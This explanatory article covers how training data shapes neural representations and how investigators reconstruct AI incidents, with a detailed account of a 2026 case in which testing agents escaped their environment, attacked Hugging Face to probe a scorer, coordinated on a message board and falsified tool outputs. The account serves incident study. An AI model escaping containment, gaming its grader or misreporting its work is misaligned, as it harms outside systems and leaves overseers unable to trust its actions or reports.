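# How Training Examples Shape a Machine-Learning System's Internal Representations, and How to Explain Its Harmful Actions After an Incident

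## How training examples become internal representations

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting them to fit examples, rather than writing every rule by hand. To make a spam filter, for instance, a developer collects messages that people have sorted into spam and not spam, then runs a procedure that changes the numbers inside a general-purpose program until its answers mostly match the sorting. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are made by the same kind of procedure on a far larger scale. During training, these systems form internal representations, which are patterns of numbers that encode something about their input or situation. These representations shape what the systems do in every situation, including those that no example covered.

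Accidents involving a machine-learning system are hard to explain because the system's behaviour comes from numbers that nobody wrote. When ordinary software does harm, an engineer can look for the faulty line, correct it, and run the program again to see whether the fault has gone. A learned system's code mostly describes how to multiply and add the numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. An investigator has to work back from the action to the representation behind it, and from there to the examples that produced the representation.

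### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A system's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed when people use the finished system. A *training example* is one item of data, or one scored attempt at a task, that the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters. The *loss* measures how far the system's output is from the desired output. *Gradient descent* reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves that parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

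The smallest case has a single parameter *w*. The system receives a number *x* and predicts *w·x*. If the right answer is *y*, the loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², and its derivative with respect to *w* is (*wx* − *y*)·*x*. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and the only training example is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The prediction is 0, the loss is 0.5 and the derivative is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is *w* = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.405. A second step raises *w* to 0.19, and after fifty steps *w* is about 0.995.

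Even here, the parameter's value is poor evidence of which examples produced it. With a second example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the average loss is lowest at *w* = 0.5, which fits neither example. A single example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5 would have led to the same value, so a person who finds *w* = 0.5 in the finished system cannot tell which set of examples it was trained on. An example can also fit rules other than the one the designer intended. If the designer intended *y* = *x*², the example *x* = 1, *y* = 1 fits that rule, and training on it brings the loss practically to zero. But at *x* = 3 the system outputs 3 instead of 9.

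### Layers, activations and features

Practical systems stack many such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer, often called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers it computes for a particular input. Activations change with each input, while the parameters stay the same.

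The examples specify a network's inputs and desired outputs, but training determines what the hidden units between them encode. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) is the classic demonstration that training can give hidden units useful representations. Its procedure runs an example forward through the network, then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The loss and the simplest weight change have the same form as in the one-parameter case. Earlier perceptron-type networks also had feature detectors, but people fixed the detectors' connections by hand.

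One test problem was mirror symmetry, deciding whether a pattern of six inputs, each on or off, reads the same from both ends. No single input gives any evidence about the answer. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network had solved the problem with two hidden units. Each unit gave mirrored positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, with sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 across the three pairs, so the weighted inputs summed to zero for symmetrical patterns and for no others. The network has so few weights that a person can see how it solves the problem by reading them.

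The other problem was closer to what language models do. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact was a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to supply the second person from the other two. Each person had their own input unit, so the input didn't indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, one hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also completed the four remaining triples correctly.

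There were only four test cases, and the two trees matched by design. The network got the test cases right because it represented an English person and their Italian counterpart almost identically, so what it learned about one carried over to the other. This matters to an investigator because the same process would have produced a wrong answer if the families had differed somewhere.

A *feature* is a property that a model represents, such as "English" or "second generation". In the family network, a feature sometimes had a unit to itself, but this is rare in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general arrangement, in which each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths *a* and *b*, the activation is *a* times the first direction plus *b* times the second. Projecting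 the activation onto a feature's direction gives that feature's strength. The best-known example is from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. The list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is roughly the list for "queen". The idea that features correspond to directions is a hypothesis about trained networks, well supported for many features and doubtful for some.

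### Which features form, and when

Gradient descent changes a weight only when the change lowers the loss on the current examples. This suggests that features form when they help with many examples, and that easier features form first. Researchers can test this on Pythia, a family of open language models with public snapshots from throughout training.

Ge, Shu and colleagues tracked features across 32 snapshots of a language model in training in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a few active features at a time. Early on, the loss dropped fast while the model learned little beyond how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurs and which token tends to follow which. Most distinct features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that depend on the preceding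 token arose at roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help the model continue a sequence seen earlier in the text arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a random sample of 100 features, more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309 and a language model scored the complexity. Whether this timing holds for other model families remains open.

Features also keep changing after performance levels off, so a flat test score doesn't show that the representations have settled. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) traces Pythia features that began as detectors of specific tokens and became detectors of whole grammatical groups, even after accuracy had levelled off.

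*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how the frequency of facts in training text relates to whether a model represents them linearly. For factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, the study tested whether one linear transformation could approximate the model's own computation from subject to answer. The main measure was how often using that transformation to edit the subject's representation changed the model's answer to the intended one. This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together in the training text. Near-perfect linear representations appeared consistently once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that count early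 or late in training.

Stars and their constellations were an exception. The pairs occurred together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B still named the constellation correctly 84 percent of the time when given five examples, yet the edits worked in only 44 percent of cases. The model got most of the answers right without any single direction or transformation that an investigator could point to. Merullo and colleagues counted occurrences and did not alter the training data, so their thresholds describe only an association, and only for factual relations.

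Usefulness is harder to measure than frequency. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures it with the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. At each of 19 snapshots of two Pythia models, the researchers found the directions along which a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, could read a concept such as part of speech. They then computed π, the share of the gradient's squared length that fell along those directions. If the concept takes up *k* of the *d* dimensions, *k* random directions would catch a share of *k*/*d* on average, so log₂(π ÷ (*k*/*d*)) is zero at chance level and rises by one each time π doubles. Concept Energy is this quantity minus the same quantity for a control task with random labels. A high value means that small changes along the concept's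 directions would improve or worsen the model's predictions more than expected.

The first clear peak in this quantity came before the steepest rise in how well the probe could read the concept for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. This order is consistent with pressure from the loss building the feature, but does not prove it. Several concepts had more than one peak, and for these there may be no single moment of learning for an investigator to find.

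Even among features that a network has fully learned, its activations represent some more strongly than others. The difference depends on how complex a feature is, how common it was in the training data and when the network learned it, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching a network the harder feature first narrows the gap between hard and easy features, but that learning order does not explain all of it. The most prominent feature in a model's activations may therefore stand out because it is simple and was learned early, and may have had little to do with the action under investigation.

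### More features than dimensions

An activation with *d* numbers has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more than *d* features. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced it in very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more of them, using directions that overlapped. A feature could be absent, share space with others, or have its own dimension, depending on how much it mattered for the loss and how rarely it was active.

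Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how features interfere. Two neurons give the two coordinates of a plane, and the directions for features A, B and C lie in that plane at 120 degrees to each other. The projection of any one direction onto another is then cos 120° = −0.5.

| Active at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
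| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is fully active, B and C each read −0.5. Applying a ReLU to the readings sets these false values to zero, so the recovery is exact. When A and B are both fully active, each reads 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all three are fully active, the activation is the same as when none are, so no method of reading can distinguish the two cases. The arrangement works well only because features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then two or more are active on about one percent of the inputs where any feature is active.

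The neuron columns show why inspecting single neurons does not isolate features. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and has the same value, −0.5, for B and C. Switching it off to remove A would also disturb B and C. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called *polysemantic*. They do not prove superposition on their own, because rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees also spreads each across both neurons, as Shi and colleagues note. In either case, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis. Sparse autoencoders respond to this problem by projecting activations into a much larger space in which each dimension should represent roughly one feature (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

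How far the toy picture holds in real models is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. It already seems to need one correction, because the toy features were mostly independent, whereas certain words in real text tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, words that occur together received overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network recover them. For example, "December" contributed to the recovery of "Christmas". The directions for the months of the year formed a circle, as researchers had earlier found in language models. Overlap between two features in a model can therefore result from their occurring together in its training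 data.

### What a training example is at each stage

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and what counts as a training example differs from one to the next.

In *pretraining*, each example is a stretch of text and the token that came next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25 percent and 0.69 if it was 50 percent. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) observes that most models still learn this way, and that the method treats different wordings as distinct even when they mean the same thing. For example, a model that expects "dad" incurs a loss when the text has "father".

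*Fine-tuning* trains the already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Typically, each example is a request and a reply that somebody wrote or selected, and the loss is often the same as before. Because people chose the examples, an investigator can in principle read a large share of them and ask why each was included.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes better-scored attempts more likely. In a simple version, the update for each attempt is proportional to its score minus the average score. If one attempt earns 1 and another 0, the average is 0.5, so training raises the probability of the first with a weight of 0.5 and lowers that of the second with the same weight. Because the score covers the whole attempt, training also makes unwanted steps in a successful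 attempt more likely, such as deleting a log file during a coding task that ends with all tests passing. The attempts are generated only during training, so unless the developer saved them, the examples that shaped the behaviour no longer exist.

### Sampling, chain of thought and distribution shift

A trained language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore act differently when given the same input. If a harmful action has a 2 percent chance of occurring on each run, fifty runs will produce it once on average, but there is a 36 percent chance that they won't produce it at all.

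Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. They generate this text in the same way as their answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a chance choice early in the reasoning can change everything after it. The chain of thought is not a transcript of the activations, and a model can act for reasons that do not appear in the text.

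Finally, the situations in which a system is used may differ from those it trained on, which is called *distribution shift*. The one-parameter system that answered 3 instead of 9 had trained only on *x* = 1 and was then given *x* = 3. A coding agent trained only in sealed test environments faces a larger shift when somebody gives it live credentials. A shift can also occur when every word in the input is familiar. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, overlapping directions help as long as words appear together as they did in training. In text where "December" appears without "Christmas", the overlap between them becomes a source of error.

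## Securing the record and reproducing the behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, its full input at that moment, and chance. After an incident, an investigator has to save the parameters and the input before they change, then rerun the system many times and count how often it acts the same way. Most later tests of a cause compare runs with and without some change, so they work only if the system still shows the behaviour.

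### What to keep

A long-standing rule in computer forensics is to collect the most short-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts the rule to AI systems, with a list of nine kinds of evidence that runs from the chips' working memory to the training data. The table condenses this list, with some additions, and shows which later tests need each kind.

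| Evidence, most short-lived first | What happens to it | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and other working memory | The chips overwrite it within or between requests | Reading internal representations |
| The full input at each step: instructions, messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, summaries | It usually disappears with the request unless the software logs it | Every rerun, with or without edits |
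| Logs, sampling settings, versions of the surrounding software | Some operators never record them, and updates replace the software | Timelines; reruns under the original conditions |
| Document stores and the agent's saved memory | People and agents keep changing them | Rebuilding what the system could see |
| Weights, with checkpoints (saved copies) from each stage of training | Stable, but the developer may retire or replace the model | Reading internal representations; finding the stage at which the behaviour appeared |
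| Training examples, scored attempts, training settings | Stable once saved, but usually only the developer has them | Tracing behaviour to examples; retraining |

If the activations are lost, an investigator can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the exact text through the model with the exact weights. The text must include the tokens the model produced. The activations cannot be recomputed without the text.

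The text has to be what the model received, which may differ from the log of the whole session. An agent that works for hours often produces more text than fits into its input, so the surrounding software replaces the earlier parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "do not contact outside servers", the log still contains it, but the model no longer had it when it acted.

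Sampling settings can change the rate of a behaviour by a large factor. The most important is *temperature*, a number that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is safe with probability 95 percent and harmful with probability 5 percent, and that these are the only two options. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The harmful token's probability becomes 0.0025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.0025), or about 0.28 percent. If the incident happened at temperature 1, an investigator who reran the model at 0.5 could easily conclude that it never produces the harmful token.

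### What each level of access supports

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Before starting, the investigator establishes what access they have, because access determines what each step can achieve. *White-box* access covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. *Grey-box* access covers the deployed system, including its logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the model's internals. *Black-box* access covers only inputs, outputs and timing.

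The paper's running example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data, corrupted a document the assistant retrieves, or hidden instructions in text it reads. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

With grey-box access, the firm can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The provider can also link the behaviour to particular fine-tuning examples. A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful advice is systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its input caused it. The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so further tests would examine a different system from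 the one that did the harm.

Files that do not change are straightforward to preserve. The investigator computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and records who has handled the file. A hash of the weights can show that nobody has altered them since it was computed, but not that they were the weights in use during the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose establishing this through *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, settings and stored documents that produced it. They list it among the field's open problems.

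Better access allows stronger tests but does not guarantee reliable results. In the example, the provider's tracing of the behaviour to fine-tuning examples is labelled "high confidence", although the paper also warns that such techniques are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider's own work is also under investigation. The people first affected by an incident usually have only logs or outputs, while the developer holds the evidence that could best explain the cause. Nobody has yet evaluated the process across a set of real investigations, and its inventors call it a scaffold, "not a validated standard".

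### Why one replay proves little

Even when the investigator has everything in the table, random sampling can make a rerun turn out differently. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, then *n* independent reruns all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it occurs in 5 percent of runs, a single rerun has a 95 percent chance of missing it. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the investigator needs 59 reruns.

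The same formula shows how to interpret a negative result. If the behaviour does not occur in 59 reruns, the upper limit on its rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate that would produce no occurrences 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁹ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.95 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of reruns gives nearly the same answer. A single rerun without the behaviour gives an upper limit of 95 percent, so it excludes only rates above that.

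Rarer behaviours need many more reruns: 299 for a rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 percent. In a widely used system, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1 percent of runs would happen about 1,000 times in a million runs, but 59 reruns would probably not reproduce it.

A replay that reproduces the action shows that the action is possible under those conditions, but is little evidence of how often it happens. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the same confidence level, with any rate above 5 percent. Comparing two conditions takes even more reruns. Suppose the action occurs in 3 of 59 reruns with the original prompt and in none of 59 with one paragraph removed. If the paragraph made no difference, all three occurrences would still fall in the first group about 12 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the paragraph mattered.

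Starting reruns from a later point in the record can save much work. Suppose one run in ten reaches the situation in which the harmful action becomes possible, and half of those runs then produce it. The rate is 5 percent for runs started from the beginning and 50 percent for runs started from that situation. Five reruns from that situation give a 97 percent chance of seeing the action at least once. The investigator should report both rates, because the second doesn't reflect how rarely runs reach the situation.

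All of this assumes that the reruns are independent and take place under the original conditions. The reruns are not independent if the agent can read notes left by earlier runs. The conditions differ if, for example, a website has changed or the provider has sent the request to a different version of the model.

### The record of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack and retrieve hidden data as proof. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

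OpenAI ran its own investigation and also brought in two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' full chains of thought. They also had about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside a shared software store. Most entries were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were separate messages.

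With both sources, the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent's tools had displayed the time. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours, and the median error was 12 seconds. Where known times were sparse, an estimate could be off by hours, so the order of events estimated to be a few minutes apart is less certain there.

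Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Because of a flaw in the test, many agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had found another way to work out the hidden data, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers found the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their messages and chains of thought show this mistaken belief, but from their actions alone the attack would have looked like a search for answers.

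OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026 describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. According to the labels, the scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts were for roughly 30 percent. Most of the agents therefore had both kinds of reason, so the two explanations differ less than they seem to. The ranking of motives also depends on labels that the investigators had no time to check carefully.

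OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to take part in the discussion. Hard tasks tend to keep agents working longer, so these figures do not separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run. Rerunning solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same allowance could separate the two effects.

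The training records suggest that rewards given during training are a plausible source of the later behaviour. According to OpenAI, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and some of these attempts earned a positive score. In one case, an agent obtained a hidden reference program, copied it into its answer and received the reward. The rising rate does not show which attempts were responsible, or whether the attack would have happened without them.

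After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often models compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than one-hundredth of its original level when the models ran with the software and system prompt of an OpenAI product. The software and prompt together therefore have a large effect, but the experiments changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Measuring a reduction of this size also takes many runs. If the original rate were 20 percent, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.2 percent, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

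### Gaps in the evidence

In the first two of their three visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much the selection covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to the selected transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six of the fifteen to the selection, along with about a quarter of a larger sample. The selection probably contained 25 to 30 percent of the messages about the attack.

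OpenAI then used a simple text search to find transcripts in which agents used the board, and supplied nearly 1,200, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked six more to an agent in the set, and could not link the last one to any agent in the set. With one miss in 100, the share of messages from agents outside the set is at most about 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Any transcript search needs a check like this, including the search Anthropic ran when it investigated its model Claude Mythos 5.

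The investigators learned from the fuller set that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They also found that agents had falsified the outputs of some of their own tools, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A dedicated search found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The true number is probably higher, because this search missed cases that the investigators knew about from other sources.

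All the falsified outputs that Wijk and colleagues saw were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues describe, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

The investigators had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis because there was so much text. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lie in the analysis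 but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although Wijk and colleagues say it made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier listed this among the questions an independent investigation should answer, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

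Part of the earlier history was also missing. Agents had used another message board in the same software store before OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch had erased the old messages, but its report says the company took the old system offline on July 5 and preserved its storage. Both accounts can be true if the new copy started empty and the old storage survives. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch.

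They could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI also removed the software store from its research environment and began to rebuild the compromised systems. These steps contained the danger but also removed the conditions in which the behaviour had occurred. The weights still exist in restricted storage, so OpenAI could run the model again. To repeat one agent's run faithfully, it would also have to restore the shared store and the messages the other agents were adding at the time.

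## Checking for a pattern that held in training but not in the new situation

Once reruns reproduce a harmful action, the investigator can use them to test possible causes. One common cause is reliance on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A system that relies on a shortcut can pass its developers' tests and still fail where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. To establish this cause, the investigator has to show that the cue predicted the right answer in training, that it stopped doing so in the incident, and that the system's behaviour depends on the cue.

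### Why training can favour a shortcut

Suppose a system learns to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape, as far as the system can detect it, indicates the right answer 90 percent of the time. The background, grass or sand, does so 98 percent of the time. For a given animal, the two cues are independent, so the background is equally likely to be misleading whether or not the shape is.

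The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which counts for or against an answer. The weights are ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.20 for shape and ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.89 for background. If a camel-shaped animal stands on grass, the total is 3.89 − 2.20 = 1.69 in favour of "cow", or a probability of about 84 percent. The system therefore follows the background whenever the two cues conflict.

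The system's accuracy in training is 98 percent, the same as it would get from the background alone. In a zoo, where either animal is equally likely to stand on grass or sand, its accuracy drops to 50 percent, although using shape alone would give 90 percent. When shape and background conflict in the zoo, the system is right only 10 percent of the time but is still 84 percent confident, so its errors can't be detected by looking for low confidence.

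The training procedure worked correctly here, because these weights are the best possible for the training photographs. Only the background indicates the right answer in 9.8 percent of those photographs, compared with 1.8 percent for only the shape, so the background is right in most cases where the two conflict. The system does learn about shape, because using both cues lowers the average loss from about 0.098 to 0.064. An investigator who finds a representation of shape in the activations therefore still can't conclude that shape decides the answer.

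### Hospital shortcuts in chest X-rays

Some of the clearest early cases came from medical imaging. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

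A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 and 0.733. Another network identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time.

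These figures show that a model could have raised its score by using the shortcut. To find out whether models did so, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well on the Indiana set as on the pooled test. When pneumonia was around ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the pooled score rose but the Indiana score did not. This is the study's strongest evidence that models used the shortcut, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because that set contained only 39 images with pneumonia.

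Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letters marking left and right, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

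DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks had the same problem. The loss also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They ran this test because the label "positive" might have meant something different in the two datasets, since images in publications are more likely to show visible disease.

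However, a good score at an outside hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that uses sex as a cue will do better than chance at both.

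### Shortcuts in current models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists scanner manufacturers, surgical skin markings and chest drains as further cues of this kind in medical imaging. It also lists evidence that networks can use cues people do not notice in the images, so looking through the training images by eye is not enough.

*RoentMod* (2025), which describes a model that edits chest X-rays, reports signs that current diagnostic models may use one medical finding as a stand-in for another. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names objects and backgrounds that often occur together as one important reason why models that answer questions about images report objects that are not there.

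Language-model agents can learn shortcuts for choosing actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code is useful. In one training run, they put the irrelevant tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" in front of every factual question. They then gave the trained agent new maths problems, each with and without the tag.

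On a set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web 40.1 percent of the time with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. For an agent trained on the same questions without the tag, the figures were 1.5 and 0.1 percent. The tag had little effect on accuracy, which was 83.0 percent with it and 84.4 percent without it, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut. A similar association with a tool that deletes files or sends messages could do much more harm than a needless search.

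Putting code-related tags on the maths problems did not produce a comparable habit of running Python on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only around a tool the agent has learned to use well. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-related tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

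The researchers varied how often another cue, an instruction about the answer's format, appeared with questions that called for search. At 80 percent, the cue still raised searches on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points, but at 70 percent it had no effect. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of this apparent threshold.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

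If shape and background had agreed in every training photograph, a system that used only shape and one that used only background would both have scored 100 percent. They would also have scored the same on any test from the same source. With the backgrounds reversed, the system that used shape would still score 100 percent, while the one that used background would score zero. This problem is called *underspecification*, which means that the training data and test scores don't determine which of several patterns a system has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to wide attention.

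Large differences of this kind exist among current models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars. Each image showed a car against a city or country background, along with a second object typical of the city or country, such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations gave eight groups of images, and the main measure was each model's accuracy on its worst group.

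Three of the models scored between 83.0 and 85.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, but their worst-group accuracies on the car test were 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent. Across all 194 models, worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) and a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Because the models differed in design and training data, underspecification may not explain all of the spread, at least in the strict sense that the same training procedure can produce systems that behave differently.

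For an investigator, another model with the same test score is a poor substitute for the one involved in the incident, because the original may have relied on a shortcut even if the other model behaves well in the same situation.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A system that acts can learn a shortcut in place of the intended aim, so that in a new situation it stays competent but pursues a different aim. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

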